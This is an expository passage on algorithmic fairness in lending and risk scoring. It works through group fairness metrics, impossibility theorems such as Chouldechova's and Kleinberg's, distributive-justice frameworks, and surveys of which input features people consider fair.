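Suppose a third bank tosses a fair coin for each applicant. On average, it approves 30 of the 60 people in group A who would repay and 20 of the 40 who would not. In group B, it approves 15 of the 30 who would repay and 35 of the 70 who would not. The approval rate, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate are all 50% in both groups, so the bank satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. It fails only predictive parity, because 60% of the people it approves in group A would repay, compared with 30% in group B.

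The bank in the original example reads the applications but fails demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues note that any procedure that ignores both the applicant's features and the group satisfies equalized odds. A bank that refused everyone would also satisfy equalized odds.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, discuss an employer that hires by lottery. They write that the lottery may satisfy demographic parity and distributive justice but "feels far from fair", because people also want employers to decide on the merits of each applicant. They suggest that procedural fairness might be measurable as sufficient accuracy, meaning whether the people selected go on to do the job well.

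Accuracy would distinguish the coin from the published points rule, because the coin is correct for only half of the applicants and the points rule is correct for 80 in 100. It would not distinguish the points rule from the secret rule based on savings and phones, which is also correct for 80 in 100. Like the other metrics, accuracy is calculated from decisions and outcomes, so it does not measure how the decisions were reached.

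A lottery suits cases where nobody has a stronger claim than anyone else, like the coin toss before a match. A bank that lent by lottery could hold the draw in public, which would make it easier to check than most classifiers. The fault of lending this way is that nothing an applicant says or has done can affect the result. Group metrics don't measure whether a procedure is open to checking or whether applicants can affect its result.

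A bank can also use a lottery for one group only. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, the philosopher Will Fleisher describes a college that selects white applicants accurately and Black applicants at random, but accepts both groups at the same rate and so satisfies demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues warn that something similar can happen without bad intent when developers have little data about one group. Equalized odds is harder to satisfy this way, because a lottery tends to accept good and bad candidates at the same rate, so Fleisher has to suppose that the college's random choices happen to satisfy it.

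### Why the metrics conflict with one another

The original bank satisfies equalized odds but fails predictive parity. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains this conflict with one equation, which takes a few steps to derive.

Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true-positive rate and FPR its false-positive rate. Let V be the share of approved people who would repay, which is the quantity that predictive parity compares. Good borrowers with loans make up p × TPR of the group, and bad borrowers with loans make up (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of bad approvals to good ones is therefore

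(1 − V) / V = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR)

and rearranging gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × TPR

In group A, p / (1 − p) is 60/40 and (1 − V) / V is 8/48, so the equation gives 1.5 × 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.2. In group B, it gives 30/70 × 14/24 × 0.8, which is also 0.2. Both results match the table.

Suppose the bank now wants the same share of approved borrowers to be good in both groups, while it still approves 80% of good borrowers in each. It keeps its decisions for group A, where it approves one bad borrower for every six good ones. By the equation, matching that ratio in group B requires a false-positive rate of 30/70 × 1/6 × 0.8, or 5.7%. The bank could then approve only 4 of the 70 bad borrowers in group B, compared with 8 of the 40 in group A, which would violate equalized odds. When base rates differ, a classifier can avoid this conflict only if it approves only good borrowers or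 only bad ones.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company that developed it, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. (The positive class here is the unfavourable one.) In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With base rates like these, a tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both groups cannot also have equal error rates. If it caught the same share of reoffenders in each group, the equation implies that its false-positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

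Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group. Of the people in a group who receive a score of 70%, for example, 70% would repay.
- People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
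- People who would not repay have the same average score in both groups.

The three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict every outcome perfectly. We can see why from the loan example. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would not. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

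0.6 = 0.6y + 0.4x in group A, and 0.3 = 0.3y + 0.7x in group B.

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so everyone who would repay gets a score of 100% and everyone else gets zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

Researchers have looked for weaker combinations of fairness criteria. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) replace calibration with a weaker condition they call Spanning, which is compatible with equalized odds in nontrivial cases.

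These theorems show that a decision-maker cannot equalise several distributions at once. They do not show that fairness in general is impossible, though people sometimes read them that way. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their result holds for any method of computing the scores and applies to human judges as much as to algorithms. The conflict is therefore within distributive justice. Publishing the rule, giving reasons and hearing objections would neither remove nor worsen it, and the theorems do not excuse the bank from doing these things.

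The metrics may not even be a good guide to distribution. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship to what happens to people. The bank's table, for instance, doesn't record the interest rate on a loan or whether a refused applicant found credit elsewhere.

### Unfairness to some conceivable group

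The theorem in Cangiotti and Loi needs only one fairness condition. They define a procedure as group-fair if people who deserve the same result have the same chance of getting it, whatever their other traits. This condition resembles equalized odds, but it uses what people deserve instead of the recorded outcome, and it applies to every trait other than desert, including traits that have no name and traits that only one person has.

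A procedure is deterministic if the same facts always lead to the same result. Cangiotti and Loi prove that a deterministic procedure which makes mistakes can't be group-fair in this sense, unless it gives everyone the same result. (They set aside perverse procedures, which tend to give people the opposite of what they deserve.)

To prove this, let X be 1 if an applicant's case contains the facts that lead to approval and 0 if it does not. Because the procedure makes mistakes, it treats some equally deserving people differently. Suppose it approves some deserving applicants and refuses others. If we group all applicants by their value of X, a deserving applicant with X = 1 is certain to be approved, and one with X = 0 is certain to be refused. Since X is not the same thing as desert, the two groups differ in a trait that should not matter, and the procedure is unfair to one of them. If the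 only mistakes are approvals of undeserving people, the same argument applies to the undeserving.

We can apply this to the published points rule if we assume that people who would repay deserve a loan. Of the 90 people who would repay, 72 have at least two points. The rule approves 80% of those who would repay in both group A and group B. But if we group these people by points instead, it approves everyone with two or more points and no one with fewer.

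The theorem is valid, but it depends heavily on counting every conceivable group. The group it finds is the set of people whom the rule refuses, so calling the rule unfair to them adds little to saying that it makes mistakes. Cangiotti and Loi anticipate a related objection, that X is not morally arbitrary because it tracks desert to some degree. They answer that sex might also correlate with desert, yet most people would still find it unfair to decide by sex. That is a good answer to anyone who relies on correlation alone. A bank could reply that borrowers have some control over whether they miss payments and none over their sex, but this is a moral argument about which traits matter, and it is not part of the formula. Cangiotti and Loi would probably welcome the reply, since they present the theorem as a reason to look for a better theory of which groups count.

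They also accept that a procedure can be group-fair for a limited list of groups. In one of their examples, a court makes mistakes but convicts innocent men and innocent women at the same rate, and convicts guilty men and guilty women at the same rate. The theorem does not prevent a bank from equalising its error rates by race or sex.

A bank that sometimes misjudges borrowers can be fair to every conceivable group only if it approves everyone, refuses everyone or holds a lottery with equal odds. If the lottery gave better odds to people with more points, good borrowers with few points would have a worse chance than good borrowers with many. Applying this standard to every trait therefore favours procedures that ignore all information about the applicant.

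### Error rates as facts about a procedure

Some philosophers think group metrics do measure procedural fairness. How often Rawls's trial convicts innocent people, for example, is a fact about the trial as a procedure. *Fair equality of chances* offers a theory of fairness for imperfect procedures along these lines, in which people with equal claims should have equal expectations of benefit, regardless of their group. If the claim depends on the true outcome and the benefit is the decision, the theory implies equalized odds. It implies a broader condition that includes predictive parity if the claim instead depends on the decision and the benefit is the true outcome.

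Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, separates procedural fairness from distributive justice but uses a metric to assess procedural fairness. He argues that a computational procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable across demographic groups, and that this is the only formal criterion of procedural fairness. He takes distributive justice to concern whether the burdens on individuals are proportionate and fit a just distribution in society as a whole.

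Whether error rates count as procedural is partly a disagreement about words. An error rate describes a procedure by what it tends to produce. Error rates matter to anyone choosing between procedures, and the accuracy model of court procedure treats them as the whole of procedural justice. But the published rule and the secret one have the same error rates, and only the published rule lets an applicant see why the bank refused her or correct her file. Someone who calls error rates procedural therefore still needs another term for what the secret rule lacks.

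A better argument for the metrics is that a gap between groups can be evidence of a bad procedure. Fleisher compares the metrics to fingerprints on a murder weapon. The murderer might have worn gloves, and an innocent owner's prints might be on a stolen knife, but a detective should still look for prints. The law article *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* similarly argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is not itself unfair, but gives important reasons to suspect unfairness.

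The strength of the evidence depends on what else we know. In the loan example, the ratio is 8 to 12 in group A and 14 to 6 in group B. The difference comes from the base rates, since the classifier treats good borrowers the same in both groups, and bad borrowers the same in both groups. Without that information, the ratios would look suspicious. An investigator might then ask why the base rates differ, which is a question more about society than about the bank.

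Fleisher retells a case by the philosopher Brian Hedden in which two groups have different false-positive rates even though their base rates are equal and nobody has treated either group unfairly. Each person randomly receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A program predicts heads whenever the label is above 0.5. Room A has twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. We should expect ten heads and ten tails in each room. Of those ten tails, the program wrongly predicts heads for three in room A and four in room B, so the false-positive rates are 30% and 40%.

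Tests of selection rates have the same weakness. According to *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, the four-fifths rule will often flag practices that need no further scrutiny and miss others that do.

Evidence also loses its value when people manipulate it. Fleisher points out that a developer could equalise COMPAS's false-positive rates by giving white defendants higher risk scores, which would leave Black defendants no better off. Fleisher calls this news management because it changes the evidence of unfairness without changing its cause. A metric is most useful as a reason to examine a procedure, and that examination has to rely on something other than the metric.

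### Blinding, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness

Three other approaches concern the decision rule itself. The simplest is blinding, also called fairness through unawareness, which removes the protected attribute from the inputs. This would rule out the secret bank's method, because a program that isn't given an applicant's group can't use it to choose which rule to apply.

Other features often reveal the group anyway. Fleisher describes a bank that scores people only by postcode in a city where Black residents live mostly in poorer areas. The bank chose postcodes in order to discriminate. Its rule is nevertheless blind to race, and its scores are equally reliable for Black and white applicants, so it passes both tests.

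Blinding also does little to equalise results. Hardt and colleagues studied 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and calculated that a lender using one cutoff for all races would keep 99.3% of the maximum profit, but that Black people who would not default would find it much harder to qualify than others. Hinsch adds that blinding can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Women cause fewer traffic accidents than men on average, but they pay the same for car insurance where insurers must ignore sex.

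Individual fairness requires a rule to treat similar people similarly. As Hardt and colleagues describe it, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues start from a measure of how different two applicants are for the decision being made. If that difference is d, their chances of approval may differ by at most d. Suppose two applicants differ only by $100 in income, and d is 0.01. A strict cutoff between them violates the condition because one has a 100% chance of approval and the other has none. To satisfy it, the bank would have to let the chance of approval rise gradually with income.

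Choosing the measure of similarity is difficult because someone has to decide whether a year of unemployment after an illness counts as much as a year of unemployment after a dismissal. The philosophers Annette Zimmermann and Chad Lee-Stronach argue that algorithms alone cannot make such judgments well enough under structural injustice. They hold that procedural justice requires an adequate view of which cases are relevantly similar, and that forming this view takes human deliberation. Even a coin toss satisfies individual fairness, because it gives everyone the same chance.

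A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the applicant belonged to another group. Testing this requires changing more than the group entry in the applicant's file, because group membership may have affected the other entries. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of college admissions. Race may affect an applicant's earlier schooling, which affects test scores, so one might require that these effects of race not change admissions decisions.

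Applying the test requires knowing what causes what, and Hardt and colleagues' two scenarios show how hard that is to learn from data. In one, group membership affects repayment directly, and the lender's score combines group membership with a financial record. In the other, group membership affects wealth, which affects repayment. Both scenarios fit the same data. Hardt and colleagues show that even with all the features from both, we could not tell the scenarios apart unless we also knew what the features meant or made assumptions about causes.

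The same pair shows that outsiders can't tell from a lender's results whether it is blind to group membership. If the first lender used group membership instead of language, its scores would not change, because language reveals group membership, but it would no longer be blind. Its records would still be identical to those of the second lender, which scores people by wealth and is blind.

All three approaches come closer to assessing procedure than group metrics do, because they can distinguish between rules that produce the same table. But they assess the rule as a mathematical function from features to decisions. If two banks use the same function, and one publishes it while the other keeps it secret, both are equally blind, equally fair to similar individuals and equally fair counterfactually. Measures that compare feature attributions between groups, which *Fairness of Explanations in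 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) surveys as a response to the limits of outcome metrics, have the same limitation. A feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to one prediction, and identical functions with identical inputs yield identical estimates.

An auditor could establish that a program is blind by reading its code. The auditor could also test it for individual fairness, given an agreed measure of similarity, or for counterfactual fairness, given an agreed causal model. The refused applicant would still have to trust that the bank ran that program on her file.

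## Philosophical analyses of what each group metric distributes

A refused applicant may also want to know whether the bank distributes credit justly. Group metrics are an imperfect guide to this because they count approvals and errors, which don't always match what people gain or lose. For example, a borrower who can't repay a loan may end up worse off than if she had been refused. Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore tried to identify each metric's assumptions about who should get what.

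### Benefit, claim and pattern

In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) analyse a group metric as a set of moral choices about the groups to compare, the benefit, the claim and the pattern. They recommend comparing socially important groups, such as races or genders, whose membership plausibly has at least a weak causal influence on the prediction or the outcome.

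The **benefit**, U, is how much good or harm a result does to the person. The simplest version needs four numbers, one for each of the four counts in the bank's table, with negative numbers for harm.

A person's moral **claim** to the benefit depends on a trait, J, such as need, merit or desert. People with the same value of J have equal claims. If only people who would repay have a claim to a loan, we should compare only those people. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe a similar choice in insurance. Health insurers often charge everyone the same premium, which treats a person's risk as irrelevant to her claim. Car insurers usually spread costs only among drivers with similar risks, so a dangerous driver has no claim to a safe driver's premium.

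The **pattern** is the rule for comparing the groups' average benefits. Baumann and colleagues discuss four:

- Egalitarianism requires the averages to be equal.
- Maximin picks, from the available options, the one that gives the worst-off group the highest average. Rawls's "difference principle" is the best-known version.
- Prioritarianism adds up the averages but multiplies the worst-off group's average by a weight, k, greater than 1.
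- Sufficientarianism requires every group's average to reach a set minimum.

In symbols, with E for an average, egalitarianism requires that

E(U | J = j, A) = E(U | J = j, B)

for each value j that matters morally. Every standard group metric is a version of this equation.

### The four metrics rebuilt

Demographic parity follows from assuming that approval is worth the same amount, a, to everyone, refusal is worth r to everyone, and all applicants have equal claims. A group's average benefit is then r + (a − r) × its approval rate. If a and r differ, two groups have equal average benefits exactly when they have equal approval rates. The same reasoning gives the other metrics with different benefits and claims. In the last column of this table, an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, except that for predictive parity a repaid loan counts as 1 and a default as 0.

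| Metric | Assumption about the benefit | People with equal claims | Averages in the loan example (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval is worth the same to everyone | All applicants | 0.56, 0.38 |
| Equal opportunity | Approval is worth the same to everyone who would repay | Applicants who would repay (the metric ignores the rest) | 0.80, 0.80 |
| Equalized odds | Approval is worth one amount to everyone who would repay, and one amount, perhaps a different one, to everyone who would not | Applicants with the same true outcome | 0.80, 0.80 for those who would repay; 0.20, 0.20 for the rest |
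| Predictive parity | Among approved applicants, repaying and defaulting have different values, the same in both groups | Approved applicants (the metric ignores the rest) | 0.86, 0.63 |

Each row includes assumptions that a reasonable person could reject. Baumann and colleagues use the example of equal opportunity between men and women in lending. A bank that adopts this metric assumes that a loan benefits every good borrower equally, that people who would default have no claim worth considering, and that equality is right even if it makes both men and women worse off.

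Predictive parity is the hardest group metric to interpret as a theory of distribution. It bases people's claims on a bank's decision, so a good borrower is left out of the comparison if the bank refuses her. Hinsch avoids this problem by treating equal predictive values as a requirement of fair procedure. He assigns differences in true-positive and false-positive rates to distributive justice, because they affect which people get jobs or credit.

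Earlier writers had connected the metrics with political philosophy. In 2018, Reuben Binns argued that "fairness" in machine learning is best understood as a placeholder for several egalitarian ideas. Baumann and colleagues report that Binns also warned that the usual criteria assume different populations value the outcomes of decisions equally.

A year later, Hoda Heidari and colleagues interpreted the metrics as forms of equality of opportunity, the ideal that people's prospects should depend on their efforts and not on circumstances such as their parents' wealth. They compared the benefit a person receives with the benefit her effort justifies. If we treat repayment as the relevant effort, people who make the same effort should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, as equalized odds requires. But people also default because they fall ill or lose their jobs, so someone who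 thinks repayment is largely luck has little reason to accept equalized odds on this ground.

### What the loans are worth to the borrowers

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Unification, Extension, and Interpretation of Group Fairness Metrics for ML-Based Decision-Making*, point out that a loan can harm someone who ends up in debt. To include that harm in the loan example, suppose a repaid loan is worth +1 to the borrower, a default −2, and a refusal 0 because it leaves the applicant where she was.

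In group A, the classifier approves 48 loans that borrowers repay and 8 that they don't. The total is 48 − 16 = 32, an average of +0.32 across the 100 applicants. In group B, it approves 24 loans that borrowers repay and 14 that they don't. The total is 24 − 28 = −4, an average of −0.04, so the bank's lending slightly harms group B on average.

Tossing a coin is worse for both groups. It gives 30 good loans and 20 bad ones in group A, or −0.10 per applicant, and 15 good loans and 35 bad ones in group B, or −0.55.

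The bank could also stop lending, or it could raise its threshold. Suppose that in both groups a higher threshold would approve 70% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would not. Group A would get 42 good loans and 4 bad ones, and group B would get 21 good loans and 7 bad ones.

| Option | Group A | Group B | Gap | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | −0.10 | −0.55 | 0.45 | −0.55 |
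| Original classifier | +0.32 | −0.04 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Stricter classifier | +0.34 | +0.07 | 0.27 | +0.07 |
| No lending | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An egalitarian who looks only at the gap ranks no lending first, then the stricter classifier, the original classifier and the coin. A defender of the worst-off group ranks the stricter classifier first and no lending second. If the stricter classifier were unavailable, both would tell the bank to stop lending. A prioritarian might not, because the original classifier's weighted total, 0.32 − 0.04k, is above zero for any weight k below 8. A sufficientarian who sets the minimum at zero would accept either the stricter classifier or no lending.

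The egalitarian's first choice, no lending, illustrates the levelling-down objection. It leaves both groups worse off than the stricter classifier would, and its only advantage is that they are equally badly off. Most egalitarians care about more than equality, so they could accept the stricter classifier after weighing the loss that no lending would cause both groups. A metric that measures only the gap between groups does not include that loss.

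The rankings also depend on who has a claim to a loan. Suppose that only people who would repay have one. Their average benefit is 0.8 in both groups under the original classifier, 0.7 under the stricter one, 0.5 under the coin toss and 0 if the bank stops lending. The groups are equal under every option, so an egalitarian has no preference. A defender of the worst-off now prefers the original classifier, because the stricter one refuses nine more people who would have repaid. The stricter one also prevents eleven defaults, but these don't count here because people who would default have no claim to a loan.

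The result also depends on the value of −2 assigned to a default. With these numbers, the original classifier benefits group B on average if a default harms the borrower by less than about 1.71. It is therefore important to find out how defaults affect people, which the usual metrics don't require.

Baumann and colleagues give a medical example in which equal rates of treatment harm patients. A new drug cures cancer but gives some patients severe side effects. Over the following year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life, a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8, and a treated patient without them loses nothing. Treatment therefore lowers a patient's expected loss only if their chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%.

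If a hospital gives a drug to exactly the patients it will probably help, it will treat a smaller share of minority patients than of majority patients when the minority is more prone to side effects. To achieve demographic parity, the hospital would have to treat minority patients whom the drug will probably harm, withhold it from majority patients whom it would probably help, or do both. Doing both would make both groups worse off. Maximin would rule this out, since the minority would do better without the change.

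### A Rawlsian case for watching defaults

In 2023, Stefan Buijsman drew on Rawls's theory to develop an approach that chooses a metric by how its errors harm the worst-off. Rawls's second principle of justice requires fair equality of opportunity, and it requires that any remaining inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp explain that fair equality of opportunity takes priority in hiring. It supports a causal test of whether an applicant's social background affects her chances.

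For lending, Buijsman relied on the part about the least advantaged, which recommends the metric that most closely tracks the financial position of the worst-off group. Buijsman argued that false positives, the loans that borrowers can't repay, are by far the costliest of the four possible results, so the bank should focus most on them. In medical diagnosis, the most harmful error may instead be the false negative, because a sick patient goes without treatment.

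In 2018, when most work on fairness judged a classifier by its immediate decisions, Lydia Liu and colleagues published simulations of how loans later affected borrowers' finances. A lender that equalised approval rates could give a disadvantaged group many loans that its members could not afford. In a substantial number of simulations, the defaults did more harm than the wider access to credit did good. According to Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, a lender that equalised false-positive rates while also aiming for accuracy did not produce this disparity in defaults.

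These simulations are a good reason not to assume that more approvals help a disadvantaged group, but they are weaker evidence for requiring equal false-positive rates as a general rule. The original classifier already has a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups, yet it harms group B on average because more of group B's applicants would default. The stricter classifier has a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups and benefits both. Since both classifiers have equal rates across groups, the benefit to group B comes from the lower rate.

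Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept that Rawls cared about how well off the least advantaged are in absolute terms, and that a bank could maximise their position directly if equal rates failed to do so. They also acknowledge that Buijsman offered no defence of Rawls's theory beyond its influence. Even a bank that followed Rawls's principle perfectly would do only a small part of what the principle requires. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp mention education and welfare programmes as other parts.

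### Fair predictions and just decisions

Matthias Kuppler and colleagues think the metrics fail to separate two tasks. In *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022), they divide automated decision-making into predicting something, such as each applicant's chance of repaying, and deciding what to do with the prediction. They call a prediction algorithm fair if its predictions satisfy a well-justified definition of fairness, and a decision rule just if it comes close to a well-justified principle for allocating the good, such as equality, desert, need or efficiency.

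On this view, a decision can be just but unfair. Suppose a bank lends to the applicants who are most likely to repay, because it thinks they deserve credit most. If its algorithm underestimates women's chances of repaying, the bank's rule is defensible but its predictions are unfair. A decision can also be fair but unjust, as when a bank predicts everyone's chances accurately but uses the predictions to find customers who are likely to incur expensive late fees.

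The distinction helps to locate the fault in the loan example. If repaying is worth +1 to a borrower and defaulting −2, a loan is a good bet for her only if her chance of repaying is above two-thirds. Of the 38 people in group B whom the original classifier approves, only 63% would repay, so the loans harm them on average. Better predictions could reduce this harm, but so could a higher threshold with the same predictions. The bank's most profitable threshold depends on its own gains and losses, so it may not be the best one for borrowers.

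Kuppler and colleagues propose a standard for predictions called error fairness, under which errors must not be systematically related to any feature of the people concerned, recorded or not. This is stricter than comparing errors between a few groups and, taken literally, comes close to requiring perfect prediction. For example, if people with secure jobs repay loans more often and the bank has no data on job security, it will tend to underestimate how likely they are to repay, and its errors will be related to an unrecorded feature.

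They also hold that the prediction step leaves little room for moral debate, since a prediction should be as accurate as possible. That works once everyone agrees on what to predict, but choosing to predict repayment, rather than how much an applicant would gain from a loan, already favours some people's claims over others'.

### Deviations from an ideal

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, three of the four people who devised the framework of benefit, claim and pattern, have since argued that matching group metrics with theories of justice is too simple. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), they observe that these theories mostly concern individuals, while group metrics concern averages. They propose judging a system in two stages. One stage measures how far the results for individuals fall short of the chosen ideal. The other checks whether the shortfalls affect some groups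 more than others, which they think is what fairness metrics are for.

They use two examples to show why both stages are necessary. In the first, every student in a class deserves a B, but the teacher gives a C to everyone from one small group. Most students get the right grade, so the class as a whole may look close to the ideal, but all the errors affect one group. In the second, a bank clerk tosses a coin to decide each loan. The clerk ignores group membership but treats many equally deserving people differently.

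Hertweck and colleagues say that comparing group averages would show no bias in the coin example. That is true if we count approvals, or if we compare only people who would repay. But if a default costs the borrower 2, the coin toss gives an average benefit of −0.10 in group A and −0.55 in group B, although it treats everyone alike. Even in their two-stage test, the result depends on how we define the benefit and the claim to it.

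Hertweck and colleagues do correct a fault in the use of averages by comparing the share of each group that reaches the minimum. Suppose people need 5 units of food to survive. In one group, 95 people get 5.1 units and 5 get nothing, for an average of 4.8. In another, 95 people get 4.9 units and 5 get 20, for an average of 5.7. A sufficientarian test of group averages would fail the first group, where 5 people starve, and pass the second, where 95 do.

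For maximin, they look at the worst-off 5% of individuals. In the loan example, 11 of the 200 applicants default even under the stricter classifier, so the worst-off 5% all have a benefit of −2. Someone who strictly prioritizes the worst-off individuals would therefore stop lending altogether, while someone who prioritizes the worst-off group would choose the stricter classifier. Many people would find stopping lending too cautious, since 63 people would repay their loans and gain from them. One might avoid this conclusion by judging each person's prospects when she applies instead of her eventual outcome.

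Hinsch rejects group fairness more completely. He argues that individuals, not groups, are the basic source of moral claims, and that it would be puzzling if a group were treated unfairly when none of its members was. Hertweck and colleagues can accept much of this, because they treat a gap between groups as a sign that errors fall on individuals in a biased way. Their account doesn't require groups to have moral claims of their own.

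Hinsch nevertheless thinks the distribution can be unjust even when every individual has been treated fairly. One reason is that the same refusal can burden people differently. A low credit rating caused by frequent moves may harm someone with a low income far more than it harms a well-paid professional. Another is that people in senior positions make decisions for everyone else, so it matters whether those positions go mostly to one group. Baumann and colleagues' framework can represent unequal burdens if we give the four results different values for different people, but someone then has to estimate those values.

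### The institutions around the model

Some critics think that metrics leave out the most important causes of injustice. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) argues that metrics distribute outcomes across groups without accounting for structural injustice, which arises from the way institutions and social relations work. Breaking results down by race, for example, does not address how an institution collected its data or defined the outcome. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, similarly objects that standard methods treat people as isolated data points. A route-recommendation program may improve traffic overall while taking customers away from shops in one neighbourhood, and a table of individual predictions would not record this.

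In the loan example, the metrics take the base rates of 60% and 30% as given. If group B repays less often because employers discriminate against its members, equalized odds will not detect this, and a perfectly accurate classifier would still lend to half as many people in group B as in group A. Narayanan concludes that we have to study a system's harms in its organisational and political context, and that discrimination is too narrow a concept to cover all of them.

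Defenders of the metrics concede much of this. Hertweck and colleagues strongly agree that metrics leave out power and social dynamics, and they urge practitioners not to treat a good score as proof of justice. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give a practical reason to keep the metrics. Developers know how to train a classifier to satisfy a statistical condition, but training one to improve people's finances over many years is harder. A metric also helps separate the classifier's effects from other influences on people's finances. *Fairness Theatre* itself uses metrics to stress-test methods for correcting a system after a vendor has built it.

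The structural critique also gives no reason to ignore a bad score, which, like Fleisher's fingerprints, is still worth investigating. The metrics have a further limit that better social data would not remove. Baumann and colleagues say it is unclear how to express Nozick's theory in their framework, because the theory judges a distribution by its history, not its pattern.

### What distributive justice demands in practice

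A bank that wants to distribute credit justly should first state what benefit it is distributing, what claim people have to it, and what pattern of distribution it is aiming for. Borrowers, investors and the bank may value different results. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), which discusses a lending platform, suggests tracking funding rates by borrowers' demographics, region and type of loan, and using conflicts between these measures to clarify what each party wants. A consistent pattern of unfunded loans among similar borrowers may indicate a systemic problem, though a single unfunded loan is little evidence of one.

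The bank also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) states that most fairness techniques require demographic data that is largely unavailable in practice. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) surveys methods that work without it. Some apply Rawls's idea by finding the people for whom the classifier does worst during training and improving their results. The survey warns that this group may consist mainly of people the classifier misclassified. Improving their results may make the classifier more accurate without helping anyone who is disadvantaged in society.

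Even when the data is complete, small groups cause the same problem as they do with the four-fifths rule. In the loan example, the 80% true-positive rate in group B is based on 30 people. If they were a random sample of a larger population, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that account for group size, partly because a fixed cutoff can also miss real gaps between large groups.

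Trustworthy records of outcomes are just as important. If a clerical error recorded 4 of group B's 24 good loans as defaults, the average benefit would appear to be −0.16 instead of −0.04. The choice of benefit also affects which records the bank needs. If a refusal counts as zero, the bank can calculate the average benefit from the loans it made, but to check equal opportunity, it would have to estimate how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

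Finally, the bank has to decide how the measure will affect its choice of classifier. It could use the measure as a constraint, considering only classifiers whose true-positive rates differ by less than 5 percentage points between groups, and then choose the one that does most for the worst-off group. Hertweck and colleagues note that Rawls similarly put fair opportunity ahead of the difference principle. Another option is to set a minimum for every group, which Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell call "levelling up". The bank could require that its lending leave neither group worse off on average. The stricter classifier meets that requirement, unlike the original.

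The bank could choose its values, collect the data, check the records and switch to the stricter classifier without disclosing any of it.

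## Experiments on trained models that compare fair process with fair outcomes

Someone who can run a bank's classifier can find out which features it uses and how much each one affects its decisions, which outcome records don't show. Computer scientists have used such tests to score how fair a model's process is. They can then train many models on the same data and check whether those with the fairest process also have the most equal outcomes.

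### Asking people which inputs are fair

Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, based their score on public opinion. They defined a classifier's process fairness as the share of people who think it fair to use every one of its features:

process fairness = people who accept every feature / people asked

A person approves of a classifier only if they accept every feature it uses, so adding a feature can never raise the classifier's score. If 95% of people accept the use of prior offences and 44% accept the use of age, a classifier that uses both features scores at most 44%. It could score as low as 39% if everyone who rejects prior offences accepts age.

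People may object to the use of a feature because it is beyond a person's control, hard to measure reliably, private or irrelevant. Data sets seldom record these properties, so Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked 200 workers about each of two data sets. One had nine features of the defendants in Broward County whom COMPAS had scored. The other had 30 features of police stops in New York, for predicting whether the person stopped was carrying an illegal weapon.

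The workers said whether each feature was fair to use, whether it was fair if it made the predictions more accurate, and whether it was fair if it caused more false high-risk ratings in one group than in another. The survey left "fair" undefined to capture people's intuitions.

Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016), in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, had already put similar questions about the COMPAS features to 100 workers. These are the shares who answered "fair" for six of the nine features:

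| Feature | Fair to use | Fair if it improves accuracy | Fair if it increases racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Sex | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

The features ranked in much the same order in the larger survey. Very conservative workers in that survey accepted more features than very liberal workers, whose approval fell further when a feature increased disparity.

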